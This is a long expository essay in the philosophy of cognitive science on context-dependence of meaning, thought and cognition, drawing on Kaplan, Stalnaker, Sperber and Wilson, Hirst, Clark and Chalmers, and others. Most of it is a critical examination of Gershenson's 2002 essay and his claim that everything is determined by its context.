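# Contextuality in the philosophy of cognitive science: how meaning, behaviour and aboutness depend on context

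## What context-dependence is

Contextuality, in the philosophy of cognitive science, is the claim that only context determines what a word means, what an action is and what a thought is about. A raised hand can be a vote, a greeting or a bid at an auction, and the arm movement alone doesn't determine which. The name comes from a 2002 essay by the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson, who held that everything is inside a context, which determines it. Most of the arguments are older than the name and come from the philosophy of language, psychologists' work on concepts, the critique of early artificial intelligence, and attempts to explain how a state of mind can be about anything at all. Writers in all four fields have to ask whether anyone can list in advance the ways in which context matters, or whether new ones keep turning up.

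Broadly, the context of an item, such as a word, sentence, gesture or belief, is the set of circumstances beyond the item itself that help determine what it means, does or is about. An item is context-dependent if its meaning, effect or truth value (true or false) differs between contexts.

### Senses of "context"

Authors who use the word usually mean something narrower, though not all mean the same thing. Mazzarella, Negro and Penco (2022), in *Contexts*, first distinguish linguistic from extralinguistic context. Linguistic context is the surrounding text, so a reader of a novel works out who "she" is from the sentences before. Extralinguistic context is the situation in which someone speaks, and philosophers have described it in two quite different ways.

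In the first description, from the philosopher David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977), the context of an utterance supplies a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world (a complete way things are or might have been). The participants' beliefs are not part of the context.

The second kind of context consists of attitudes. Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, identifies context with what the parties to a conversation jointly take for granted. A proposition is common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. He requires acceptance rather than belief because people often go along with something for the sake of argument. Common ground changes as people talk. If Alice tells Bob that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob didn't know she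 had a sister, he assumes that Alice would know and accepts that she has one. Both can then rely on it. People can also be wrong about their common ground. If Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the man's glass holds Perrier, the two are presupposing different things, and Stalnaker calls such a context defective.

In *Relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) doubt that hearers work from shared knowledge. To be sure that an assumption was mutual, speaker and hearer would have to make an infinite series of checks (does she know that I know that she knows?), but understanding a sentence takes only a second or so. Settling for probable mutual knowledge does not help much, since each further layer is less likely than the one below. They define a context as "a subset of the hearer's assumptions about the world", which may include memories, religious beliefs and guesses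 about the speaker's mood. In their example, a guest who wants to stay awake accepts an offer of coffee by saying "Coffee would keep me awake", but the host assumes the guest does not want to stay awake and takes the answer as a refusal. The objection to shared knowledge is less serious for Stalnaker than it may seem, because he offers his definition as an idealization of what speakers may presuppose, whereas Sperber and Wilson want to describe the hearer's thought process.

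Anthropologists and linguists have used the word "context" more widely still. Attardo (2016), in *Context as Relevance-Driven Abduction and Charitable Satisficing*, traces the wide use to Bronisław Malinowski, who included facial expression, gesture, bodily activity, the people present and the part of the environment they are working on. In this sense, context is an agent's physical and social surroundings, and it applies to actions as much as to speech. It has no obvious limit, and Attardo worries that on a natural reading the context of every utterance is the entire universe. He proposes that people stop at the first acceptable interpretation they find. This would explain how they manage to interpret utterances, but it doesn't specify what belongs in a context.

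### A rule and a content

Kaplan's account of the word "I" is a clear example of context-dependence. He separates two kinds of meaning, character and content. The character of "I" is the rule that competent speakers know, which is that the word refers to the speaker or writer. Content is what someone says by using the word on a particular occasion. If Ann says "I was insulted yesterday" on Monday and Bea says the same words on Tuesday, the character is the same but the content is different, because Ann has said that Ann was insulted on Sunday and Bea has said that Bea was insulted on Monday. Even if both statements are true, their contents differ because one insult could have happened without the other.

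The rule for "I" is enough to fix what it refers to, so a speaker who sincerely believes that he is someone else still refers to himself. The rule for "that" is not enough, and the speaker has to add something, typically by pointing. The rule for "here" does not fully settle its reference either, because the word can cover a room or a country. François Recanati's *Literalism and Contextualism* (2003) argues that how much it covers depends on what the speaker means. By contrast, Kaplan gives a sentence whose content never shifts: "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077." Anyone who utters it, in any year, says the same thing, though whether it is true depends on what happens.

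### Dependence as a function

Let *x* be an item, *c* a context and *v* a value, and let *f*(*x*, *c*) = *v*. The item is context-dependent if *f*(*x*, *c*₁) differs from *f*(*x*, *c*₂) for at least one pair of contexts, and context-independent if *f* returns the same value for every *c*. Kaplan's characters have this form, since they are functions from contexts to contents. A content is in turn a function from possible states of the world to truth values.

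Take the sentence "Malik is tall", where Malik is five years old and 130 cm. In *c*₁ a teacher is comparing the five-year-olds in her class. In *c*₂ a photographer is arranging Malik's whole family, adults included, and wants the tall people at the back. Suppose a five-year-old counts as tall above 118 cm, and a member of the family group above 175 cm (the exact figures do not matter). Then:

- *f*("Malik is tall", *c*₁) = true, because 130 is more than 118.
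- *f*("Malik is tall", *c*₂) = false, because 130 is less than 175.

Malik is the same height in both conversations, but the comparison class differs, and so does the content of the sentence. If Malik grew ten centimetres, the facts would change, and the truth value could change within a single context. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* gives the reverse case: "Mark is short", said of a man of 185 cm, is true in a conversation about basketball players and false in one about American citizens.

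The examples so far suggest that context-dependence is listable, meaning that someone could write down in advance a fixed set of factors and a rule that leads from them to the value. The value of "I" depends on one factor, the speaker, while the value of "tall" depends on a comparison class and a cut-off. Dependence is open-ended if no list drawn up in advance would cover the factors that matter.

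The philosopher David Lewis tried to list the features of context that meaning depends on, but in Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "General Semantics"*, he admits that his packages of features were "far too small". He proposes specifying only the world, the time and the speaker, and deriving everything else from them: the place is wherever the speaker is at that time, and the right degree of precision is whatever the preceding conversation has made appropriate. These three items identify a context without describing it, and no one could yet apply a rule that relies on whatever the conversation has made appropriate. So a short list of coordinates is no evidence that context-dependence can be captured in a list, because that list would have to contain the factors that meaning depends on.

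### Four claims

People who say that everything depends on context may have any of four claims in mind. They run, roughly, from weak to strong.

- The occurrence claim: everything that anyone says, does or thinks occurs in some context.
- The variation claim: the same item has different values in different contexts.
- The no-core claim: no part of an item's value stays the same across contexts.
- The relative-truth claim: even when every word has its reference, what a speaker has said is true only relative to a context.

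Hardly anyone would deny the occurrence claim, but very little follows from it. In particular, the fact that something always happens in a context doesn't show that its value varies with the context. Kaplan's sentence about 1977 occurs in a context each time someone utters it, but its content stays the same.

The words "I" and "tall" are enough to establish the variation claim for some items, but they don't show how many. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel guessed that more than 90 per cent of the declarative sentences people produce depend on circumstances outside language, a figure that Recanati (2002) quotes as a hypothesis in *Relativized propositions*.

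The claim that words have no core meaning shared across contexts needs much more support. "I" is a counterexample if the claim covers all words, since the rule for "I" is the same whoever says it. Defenders have a stronger case with ordinary descriptive words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a few radical philosophers, including Charles Travis, who deny that words have conventional meanings, and raises the question of what "red" contributes in common to red hair, a red car, a red light and a red apple. The difficulty of answering is some evidence for the claim, though there could be a common core that we have failed to state.

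Some forms of the relative-truth claim are mild. Arthur Prior treated a tensed sentence as expressing something true at some times and false at others. John Perry's example, which Recanati discusses, is a four-year-old who says "it's five o'clock". What she says is true only relative to a time zone, even if she has never heard of time zones. Neither case supports the no-core claim, since the content stays the same while its truth value changes. Nor does either show that nothing is ever simply true, because one can add the time zone and ask again whether what she said is true.

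### Putting the context into the description

Adding the time zone is an example of the standard reply to contextual claims of every kind. "Malik is tall" varies with context, but "Malik is tall for a five-year-old" varies much less. In general, if *f*(*x*, *c*) = *v*, then the statement "in *c*, *x* has the value *v*" should be true whoever makes it and wherever they are. Rudolf Carnap and Bar-Hillel both held a version of this. If John says "I am hungry" at time *t*, he could have expressed the same proposition by saying "John is hungry at *t*". Recanati calls this the transformability thesis, and reports that philosophers widely accepted it in the first half of the twentieth century but now commonly reject it.

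One reason for the change is that John may have forgotten who he is or lost track of the time. He can then assert "I am hungry" while rationally denying "John is hungry at *t*". Prior made a similar point with "Thank goodness that's over", since nobody feels that relief about a date. Nelson Goodman objected that "L'Angleterre" is a good translation of "England" even though a reader needs outside knowledge to see that it is. His answer seems right about truth conditions, but it doesn't explain why the thought "I am hungry" leads John to go to the kitchen, so it won't satisfy anyone who studies thinking.

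The other reason concerns completeness, and it matters more for the general question. The reply works when the dependence can be listed. Once the speaker and the time are named, nothing in "I am hungry" is left to vary. In a case that Recanati takes from Scott Soames, a man sits down at a coffee-shop counter and says "I would like coffee, please." His words do not specify whether he wants beans, grounds or liquid, or whether he wants a drop or a barrel, but the waitress brings a cup of fresh coffee without hesitating. We could add to the sentence that he would like a cup of brewed coffee. But presumably he also wants it hot, today, and in front of him rather than in a locked cupboard, and the words for these conditions ("hot", "in front of") need interpretation too.

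A defender can reply that each new factor is easy to add once somebody thinks of it. This is true, but the factor is added only after the case that revealed it. One can always say "in this very context, the words mean what they mean here", which is never false but doesn't help anybody who meets the words in a new context. So if the dependence is open-ended, the reply correctly describes every past use but gives no rule for the next one. The coffee order does not prove that the dependence is open-ended, because any finite number of examples fits both a very long list of factors and an endless one.

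The same move has a formal version. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a logic whose basic relation, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, is *ist*(*c*, *p*), meaning that proposition *p* is true in context *c*. Akman and Surav (1997) note in *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling* that McCarthy always treats such a formula as asserted within an outer context. Putting the context into the description therefore leaves another context outside it. This is harmless when the outer context does not affect the value, which has to be checked case by case.

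### Causing and constituting

Something can depend on its context causally or constitutively. The dependence is causal when the context changes what happens, as when a cold room slows a typist's fingers. It is constitutive when the context makes an act the kind of act it is. A woman who signs her name on a contract enters into an agreement, but she would not if she made the same strokes on a napkin to try out a pen. We can tell the two kinds of dependence apart by holding the process itself fixed, varying the surroundings and asking whether the thing has become a different kind of thing.

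The guest who said that coffee would keep him awake illustrates the difference between causal and constitutive dependence. The host's assumptions caused him to hear a refusal, but they did not turn the guest's acceptance into one. Sperber and Wilson's contexts are mostly causes of this sort, which help explain how a hearer reaches an interpretation. Kaplan's are constitutive, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking, whatever any hearer concludes. An experiment in which people respond differently in different rooms therefore shows causal dependence, but leaves open whether the rooms partly constitute the responses.

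The distinction matters most for thought. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", which has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. A belief about Paris and a map of Paris both have it, but a pebble ordinarily does not. The content of a belief or sentence is what it represents, for instance that it is raining. Everybody agrees that surroundings cause people's thoughts. Philosophers dispute whether surroundings also help make a thought the thought it is, so that two people who were alike on the inside might be thinking about different things.

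### Whether "context" names one thing

The computational linguist Graeme Hirst (1997), in *Context as a Spurious Concept*, doubted that there could be a theory of context as such. He compared "context" with "stressor". A traffic jam can be a stressor for one driver and not for another, so we can't tell whether it is one by examining the jam without considering its effect on the driver. Similarly, Hirst thought that almost anything can be a context, and that we can identify it as one only by its effect on an interpretation.

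Hirst's main target was the logic that McCarthy had developed with Saša Buvač, which takes contexts as undefined objects, all of one type, in which propositions can be true. He accepted it for databases that make different, fixed assumptions about the price of aircraft parts. But he argued that speakers and hearers build the context of a conversation as they go. In 1992 Ross Perot warned of a "giant sucking sound" as American jobs left for Mexico. Three years later Jesse Jackson reused the phrase in an article about Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The article had not mentioned Perot until then, but the allusion made his remark part of the context for any reader who caught it. If any remembered phrase can become a factor in this way, that is also a reason to suspect that the factors are open-ended.

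Hirst's comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion than his title suggests. "Poison" is also a word for things with a certain effect, yet toxicologists have good theories of particular poisons. Hirst likewise accepts theories of particular kinds of stressor, and he thinks researchers can make progress on particular kinds and elements of context. His criticism therefore doesn't count against treating the speaker as a factor for "I", the comparison class as one for "tall", or common ground as one for presupposition. Nor does it rule out the notation *f*(*x*, *c*), as long as *c* is shorthand for whatever circumstances matter to *x* and doesn't range over a single sort of object. Claims about context in general are harder to defend. If a context is just whatever helps to settle a thing's value, then "everything is determined by its context" comes close to "whatever determines a thing determines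 it". Anyone who means more than that has to say which circumstances determine the thing, and how.

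## Gershenson's claim that everything is determined by a context

Gershenson (2002), in *Contextuality*, makes a very broad claim about context, that everything is "related, inside, and therefore determined by a context". The archive lists the essay as an unpublished and unrefereed technical report of the University of Sussex, and Gershenson says in the conclusion that the ideas are not fully developed, so it would be unfair to hold every loose phrase against him. But he spells out a line of thought that many people find tempting, and he has kept to it. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, still cites the essay for the claim that all actions and decisions are contextual.

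### What Gershenson means by a context

Gershenson offers a loose "notion" of context rather than a definition, because he thinks definitions make concepts less flexible by sharpening their boundaries. In his notion, a context is the set of circumstances and conditions that "surround and determine" an idea, theory, proposition or concept. These can be spatial, temporal, personal, social or cultural, among other kinds.

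It is reasonable to work with a vague word, but Gershenson's notion of context already includes the idea of determining, so the thesis comes close to the empty claim that whatever determines an idea determines it. Leaving the word undefined doesn't make it neutral either. The anthropologist Paolo Heywood (2026) argues in *The Context of Contextualism* that context, in anthropology, is a theoretical commitment that shapes what researchers see.

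Gershenson adds that no one can describe a context completely, since every natural system is connected to the rest of the universe. This does not show that context-dependence is open-ended, because a context can have endlessly many circumstances of which only a few matter. Nobody could completely describe the room in which Ann says "I was insulted yesterday", but we only need to know who is speaking to know whom "I" refers to.

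His main example is the concept "cat". He considers it in veterinary medicine, violent cartoons, talk of naughty pets and Broadway musicals, and finds no property that cats share in all of these except being a cat. Most have four legs and fur, but some have lost legs in accidents and some breeds have no fur. Most are mammals, but a wooden cat isn't. Still, any fluent speaker of English understands "hey, look! A cat!", because, he says, speaker and hearer share enough of a context. He concludes that the context of use determines a concept "in part".

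This is the no-core claim applied to one word, and it depends mostly on the wooden cat. Carvings, cartoon characters and singers in costume are cats only in the sense that they depict or portray cats. The remaining animals have plenty in common, starting with their ancestry. Gershenson seems to rely on this himself when he remarks that mutant and injured animals would still be cats, since he doesn't make that judgement depend on a context. He counts Liane Gabora and Diederik Aerts, who study how context changes concepts, among those with compatible views, but one example can't settle how ordinary concepts behave in general.

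Contexts also nest. The narrowest one in his example is the mind of Víctor Gershenson at 9:40 one September evening, thinking about his cat Ginebra. Around it are the wider contexts of Víctor's mind in general, the people in Mexico City, those in Mexico, those in the world, and everyone who has ever lived. In the narrowest context, he says, probably only black females with white paws count as cats, and wider contexts let in striped, grey and male ones. But surely Víctor would not deny, even while thinking of Ginebra, that the striped tom next door is a cat. The circumstances have a causal effect on which animals he is thinking about, but that gives no reason to think that his concept of a cat has shrunk.

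### Absolute being, relative being and errors

The claims about truth rest on a distinction between absolute and relative being from Gershenson's earlier papers. Absolute being is what a thing is independently of any observer. It includes infinitely many properties, so no one can grasp it whole. Relative being is what the thing is for a particular observer. It is finite and depends on that person's experience, reasoning and beliefs. In *Complex Philosophy*, Gershenson gives the example of a single table that is decorative for one person, small but practical for another, and ugly and fragile for a third. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen later likened absolute being to Kant's thing in itself, the object apart from anyone's experience of it.

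*Complex Philosophy* has a second example, which matters more for what follows. A ball is half white and half black. From one side it looks completely white, from the other completely black, and from most places something in between. Gershenson says that our viewpoints have no effect on the ball's colour, and that to learn it we should combine as many viewpoints as we can. (He warns against taking an average, since most of the viewers might be standing on the same side.)

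Gershenson also ranks contexts, calling one that contains another "less incomplete", and he advises us to enlarge our contexts instead of looking for absolute truth. He says we can approach absolute being as closely as we want, but it is hard to see what closeness means here, because any finite list of properties leaves out infinitely many. He partly concedes this in an earlier paper, *Comments to Neutrosophy*, where he allows that a small context might be closer to absolute being than a larger one that contains it, and says that people can only hold beliefs about this, not discuss it.

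Gershenson describes errors as mismatches within a context. When he types a faulty line of code, his brain and body still follow the laws of nature, so nothing has gone wrong in absolute being. There is an error only because the program did not do what he expected or wanted. He therefore holds that all ideas are valid in the context in which they arose, and that inconsistencies appear only once the context has grown, which may take a few seconds or two thousand years. Similarly, he says that a frog that snaps at any small dark moving object makes no mistake in its own context.

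Part of this is right, since nothing counts as an error without some aim or expectation. But suppose a programmer finishes a payroll program in October, and in February it pays nobody because she forgot that February is short. The program was already wrong in October, even though it agreed with everything in her mind. She decides what the program should do, but not whether it does it. Gershenson's wording varies on this point. He says both that an error occurs when someone detects an inconsistency and that there will always be potential errors left to find.

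### The argument, step by step

Gershenson does not number his steps, but his argument seems to be this:

1. Every use of an idea occurs in a context.
2. The context partly determines the idea.
3. No one can take in all contexts.
4. So every judgement that something is true is relative to a context.

Gershenson starts from the claim that everything occurs in a context, from which little follows. He infers that whatever is in a context is determined by it, but a coin in a drawer gets none of its value from the drawer.

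Partial determination is plausible too, at least for many words. But Gershenson drops the words "in part" without argument, both in the abstract of his essay and in the notion of a context. In the notation *f*(*x*, *c*) = *v*, partial determination means that *v* depends on both *x* and *c*. If the context determined the value by itself, *v* would depend on *c* alone, and any two words in the same context would have the same value, so "cat" and "dog" would mean the same thing whenever a vet used both in one sentence.

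One could avoid this result by counting the word itself and the conventions of English as part of the context. The context then does determine the value, but only because it includes everything that could determine it. That includes the word's standing meaning, the meaning it has by convention before any particular use, which may well be the same in every context. So the step from "partly determined" to "determined" either gives an absurd result or changes what "context" covers.

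Gershenson gives two reasons for claiming that no one can take in all contexts. The first is that things have infinitely many properties, and we can consider only finitely many. The second is that a context of all contexts would have to contain itself, which he compares to Russell's paradox. But that paradox concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't. The contradiction comes from the words "do not". Containing oneself is odd, but not in itself contradictory. We can still accept his claim without the paradox, since nobody knows everything.

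Gershenson concludes that truth is relative to a context, but his own example of a ball that is half black and half white counts against this. A viewer who sees only the white side and says "the ball is completely white" says something false because her access to the ball is limited. Gershenson can't simply call her statement true for her, because he has told us that the ball is half black whatever she sees. Limited access explains why people judge differently and make mistakes, but it doesn't make truth relative.

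Gershenson seems to assume wrongly that an absolute truth would have to be infinite, so that no limited context could hold it. This is right about the complete truth about a thing, which would cover all its properties. But "there is some black on the ball" is a short sentence, and it is true even for a viewer who can't see the black.

The table suits Gershenson's purpose better. Whether it is ugly may well depend on who is looking, with no further fact to be wrong about. But extending this from taste to shape or weight would take another argument. A defender could also say that Gershenson meant only that people always judge from a limited standpoint. That is probably true, but someone who believes in absolute truth can accept it.

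### Do parallel lines meet?

Gershenson opens the essay with an example from geometry. He says that any mathematician a couple of centuries ago would have denied that parallel lines intersect, but that we can now say they do if we are using a geometry such as Lobachevsky's or Riemann's.

The example needs some correction. If "parallel" means "in the same plane and never meeting", parallel lines do not meet in any geometry, by definition. The geometries differ in how many parallels there are. Given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the given line in Euclid's plane, infinitely many never meet it in Lobachevsky's, and none do in Riemann's. Whether two lines that cross a third at right angles can meet does depend on the geometry. On a flat sheet they never meet. On a globe, the counterparts of straight lines are great circles, the largest circles one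 can draw on it, and two meridians both cross the equator at right angles and meet at the poles.

Whether one claim has changed its truth value depends on what we mean by "line". If a line is whatever the axioms of a given geometry describe, there are two claims, one about lines on a flat sheet and one about great circles, and both are true for everybody. Euclid could have agreed that meridians meet at the poles without giving up any theorem. If a line is something physical, such as the path of a light ray in empty space, there is one claim, and its truth depends on the shape of space, which is a fact about the world, as Malik's height is. Neither reading makes the truth relative to the person judging. The example shows that the question is incomplete until someone names a geometry, but we can list the geometry as a factor.

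Other examples work in the same way. The 2001 paper gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 in decimal and 1 + 1 = 10 in binary, which are two ways of writing the same number. In the essay, the morning star is the evening star for an astrophysicist, because both are Venus, but not for someone in a contemplative mood, who sees one in the morning and the other in the evening. The astrophysicist would also agree about when each is seen.

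### Context-dependent logic

Gershenson turns the thesis into what he calls a context-dependent logic, in which a proposition *P* has a truth value only relative to a context *C*. The value may be a pair of numbers, because he draws on his own "multidimensional" logic, which scores truth and falsity separately. A proposition with the value [1, 0] is true and not false, one with [0, 0] is neither, and one with [1, 1] is both.

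Gershenson's example is "the king of France wears a wig". He holds that it is neither true nor false in the context of the twentieth century, when France had no king, but true and not false in the context of 5 p.m. on the day of Louis XIV's coronation. The dependence here is on the date, which can be listed, so a speaker can remove it by putting the date into the sentence. The context also doesn't determine the truth value by itself. Louis was fifteen at his coronation in 1654, and if he wore his own hair that afternoon, the sentence is false in that context, whatever anybody there believed.

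Bertrand Russell counted such sentences about the king of France as false in the twentieth century, because there was no such king. He and Gershenson agree on the date and the facts, but differ over how the word "the" works. Gershenson would also include the choice of logic in the context. "This phrase is false" is both true and false in his own logic, 0.5 in Jan Łukasiewicz's logic of intermediate truth values, and a question mark in Aristotle's. So *C* includes both the circumstances a sentence is about and the theory used to grade it, and it isn't clear that one letter should stand for both.

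An argument may take its premises from several contexts. Gershenson says that such premises hold in the union of their contexts, *C*ᵤ = *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ, though the argument may fail in each context taken alone. If the contexts contradict each other, he calls the union paraconsistent, and reasoning in it requires a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement, as it does in classical logic. For example, "France has a king", from 1700, and "France has no king", from 1950, both hold in the union. But they contradict each other only because we dropped the dates. If we keep them, France had a king in 1700 and none in 1950, and any logic can represent both facts without contradiction.

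Gershenson himself raises what he calls the silly proposition problem. Any silly proposition is true in at least one context, so we need a way to tell silly contexts from sensible ones. He suggests that experience may help, and that evolution helps useful contexts outlast silly ones. Theorems raise a similar problem, because we can find axioms to suit any theorem, however silly. *Comments to Neutrosophy* offers no complete solution to this problem.

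The rule for unions makes the problem worse than he allows. Any proposition *P* is true in some context, and so in every union that includes that context. The same goes for not-*P*. A context that took in all the others would therefore make every proposition both true and false, and we would learn nothing from hearing that something was true in it. No one can reach such a context, but Gershenson urges us towards it when he tells us to take in as many contexts as we can. He says that taking in a silly idea means trying to understand what led people to it. That is good advice, but understanding why someone believes *P* is different from accepting *P* as true.

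### Dissolving disputes about the mind

The essay's main example is the question "where is the mind?" Gershenson contrasts individualists, who locate the mind in the brain, with active externalists, who say that it includes parts of the body and the world. He thinks that each camp has its own concept of mind. People who use the word for reasoning and deliberation will side with the individualists, and people who also use it for perception and bodily coordination will side with the externalists. Anyone who understands both usages can agree with both camps, and the problem "just evaporates".

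The best-known externalist example does not fit this diagnosis. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything down in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she consulted her memory, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory. An individualist would also count belief and memory as mental, so the disagreement can't come from externalists using a broader concept of mind that includes bodily skills.

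Clark and Chalmers also anticipate the objection that the dispute is only about words. They decline to debate standard usage, and argue that we *ought* to use "belief" so that Otto has one, because the word would then pick out a more unified kind of thing and give simpler explanations. If we deny that he has one, every explanation of what he does needs an extra clause about what is written in his notebook.

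Gershenson cites Adams and Aizawa (2001) as individualists. In *The bounds of cognition*, they accept that the skull is not a theoretically important boundary, and that a process extending beyond it could in principle be cognitive. They deny that this happens when people use tools, for two reasons. First, a cognitive process involves non-derived content, meaning content that does not come from convention. Ink in a notebook means something only because people have agreed on what the marks mean, whereas Inga's memory is about the museum without any such agreement. Second, memory in the brain shows regularities, for instance in how well people recall the first and last items of a list. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any interesting regularities cover photo albums, address books, databases and strings around the finger.

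Adams and Aizawa then do roughly what Gershenson recommends and use separate words, one for cognition as they understand it and another for whatever the externalists mean. They still disagree with the externalists, because they predict that the first notion will produce a natural science and the second will not. If the dispute were only about a word, using two words would have ended it.

Their position has weaknesses too. The prediction about tools is, as they say, speculation. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, a later defence of their view, concedes that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of what makes something cognitive, and *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010), a reply to them, calls their definition stipulative. The choice of definition does play some part in the dispute, and Gershenson is right to that extent. Clark and Chalmers say that in intermediate cases the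 answer may depend on the standards in play where someone asks the question. But they say this about cases such as a pocket organiser that its owner consults only sometimes, and they think the answer about Otto is clear.

Gershenson treats disputes over consciousness in the same way. He points out, plausibly, that people attach different concepts to the word. Then he puts dualism, reductionism and Max Velmans's reflexive monism into one context and finds no conflict between them. In his account, mind emerges from matter, so dualists need not worry about how the two are related, and reductionists can describe mind as an emergent property. In reflexive monism, mind and matter determine each other as parts of the same thing. But Descartes, whose terms Gershenson borrows, held that the mind is a separate substance that could exist without the body, and a mind that emerges from matter could not.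 So Gershenson removes the conflict by replacing dualism with a view that Descartes rejected. Even if everyone agreed on the words, people could still ask whether a mind could exist without a body.

### Cognition as something observed

A year after the essay, Gershenson applied the approach to cognition in *On the Notion of Cognition* (2003). He says that a system is cognitive if it knows something, and that it knows what to do in a situation if it acts successfully there. Success depends on a context and an observer, so a bee is cognitive in the context of navigation but not in that of chess. In a suitable context, a tree knows when spring comes, because it blossoms, and a rock knows how to fall. He concludes that cognition is observed in a system rather than possessed by it. His evidence is that researchers can model the same behaviour with explicit rules, artificial neural networks or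 simple reflexes, so none of these can be what cognition is.

The bee example supports a weaker claim than this. A bee can navigate but can't play chess, and both are facts about the bee. We have to specify the task, but whether the bee can do it doesn't depend on who is watching.

His later paper with Francis Heylighen has a much better example of dependence on an observer. They consider a system with four possible states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The system's entropy, *H* = −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, measures how evenly the probability is spread, and researchers often take a fall in entropy as a sign that a system is organizing itself. Whether the entropy falls depends on which states the observer groups together.

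| How the observer groups the states | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| a1 with a2, b1 with b2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

So the system becomes more ordered under one grouping and less ordered under the other two. The observer is free to choose the grouping, but everyone who uses the same grouping gets the same numbers. This is the kind of context-dependence whose factors can be listed, and here the only factor is the grouping. If cognition depended on an observer in this way, it would be no less objective than the entropy.

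Gershenson wants something stronger for cognition, and two objections that Adams and Aizawa raise against other writers apply to him. The first is that the notion of cognition becomes so broad that it applies to everything. Adams and Aizawa think "pancognitivism", the view that everything is cognitive, is so plainly false that any theory leading to it must be mistaken. Gershenson accepts it, and says that humans and atoms differ in complexity but not in the essential nature of their cognition. He admits that so broad a notion is less practical. We also learn very little about bees from the fact that they have cognition in common with rocks.

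The other objection is a regress. Suppose Mike's thoughts have content only because Ike interprets him as having them. Ike's interpretation has content too. If that content comes from a third person's interpretation, the same problem arises again, and if Ike has it in his own right, Mike could have had it too. Similarly, Gershenson says a cognitive system needs an observer. But observing is itself cognitive, so either the observer needs an observer, and so on, or some systems possess cognition without needing an observer. He says we describe our own cognition, but describing is also something a cognitive system does. He might reply that cognition in itself is the same in all systems, but then every system possesses it, and it is not merely observed.

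*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that what a physical system computes depends on how an observer maps its states onto symbols. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if low stands for 1. The paper concludes that computation can't be the basis of consciousness, because computation has no significance apart from an observer. That argument works only if consciousness, unlike computation, does not depend on an observer, so its conclusion is nearly the reverse of what Gershenson says about cognition.

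### Relativism, and the thesis applied to itself

Gershenson denies that his view means "anything goes". He calls each person's own context a *Seelenzustand*, a German word he translates as "soul state". These contexts overlap because we learn most of what is in them from each other. Our experiences are also alike, because we live in similar environments in the same universe, and experience limits what our contexts can be. He calls his view a contextual relativism grounded on experience.

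The appeal to social learning explains why people agree, but a whole society can agree on something false. If truth is relative to a context and everyone shares the context, the shared mistake is true. The appeal to a common universe is a better defence, because a whole society can be wrong about a world that is the same for everyone. But then the claim that we all live in the same universe must be true regardless of context. If it were true only in some contexts, it couldn't be used to correct beliefs in the others. So the defence succeeds only if Gershenson gives up the idea that truth about the world is relative and claims only that our views of it are partial, as with the ball.

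He also concludes that we should be tolerant, since we can't completely prove that any context is better than another. This doesn't follow, because by the same reasoning an intolerant person's context is as valid as a tolerant person's. We need some value in addition to the thesis to prefer tolerance. Gershenson had some sense of the problem, since he asks in the 2001 paper whether such a view might lead to indifference.

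If Gershenson's thesis that every truth is relative to a context holds in every context, it looks like an absolute truth, which he says we can't have. If it holds only in some contexts, people in the others are right to reject it. Gershenson accepts the second option. In *Complex Philosophy* he says that his ideas, too, depend on their context and will become obsolete. He then argues that if they become invalid, his prediction will have come true, and if they don't, they are valid. He calls this a paradox and says paraconsistent logic can handle it. *Comments to Neutrosophy* has a bolder version of the argument, in which an opponent who says "Your system is wrong" thereby proves it right.

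But correctly predicting that a theory will fail does not make the theory right. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be dry and that one of today's forecasts will be wrong, and it then rains, the second statement is true and the first is still false. The opponent who says "Your system is wrong" confirms only that somebody disagrees with Gershenson, which anyone could have predicted of any theory. A paraconsistent logic allows a person to accept a contradiction without accepting everything else, but it gives no reason to accept the contradiction.

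Gershenson could consistently say that the thesis is true in his context and invite others to share it. He would then need to give them a reason that counts in their contexts as well as in his. The modest version of his view, that people always judge from a limited standpoint and may be wrong, avoids this difficulty because it can be true even though it applies to the person who makes it.

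## Whether sentences mean anything fixed apart from context

Gershenson argued for contextuality from one word, "cat", and mostly from examples of wooden cats. Philosophers of language have better evidence, drawn from whole sentences used literally. They ask whether a sentence such as "the leaves are green" has truth conditions of its own (conditions the world must meet for it to be true) or has them only when someone uses it on a particular occasion. Contextualists hold that it has them only in use.

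### Frege and Wittgenstein

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege advised readers to ask what a word means only in the context of a sentence, never in isolation. He was thinking of number words. Someone who looks for a thing or a mental picture that "four" stands for will find nothing suitable and may decide that numbers exist only in people's heads. Frege looked instead at sentences such as "Jupiter has four moons" and asked what the word contributes to them. The context in his principle is the sentence, not the situation in which someone says it, so "four" can make the same contribution wherever it occurs. Recanati treats Frege as the founder of the tradition that gives sentences truth conditions independently of anyone's speech acts.

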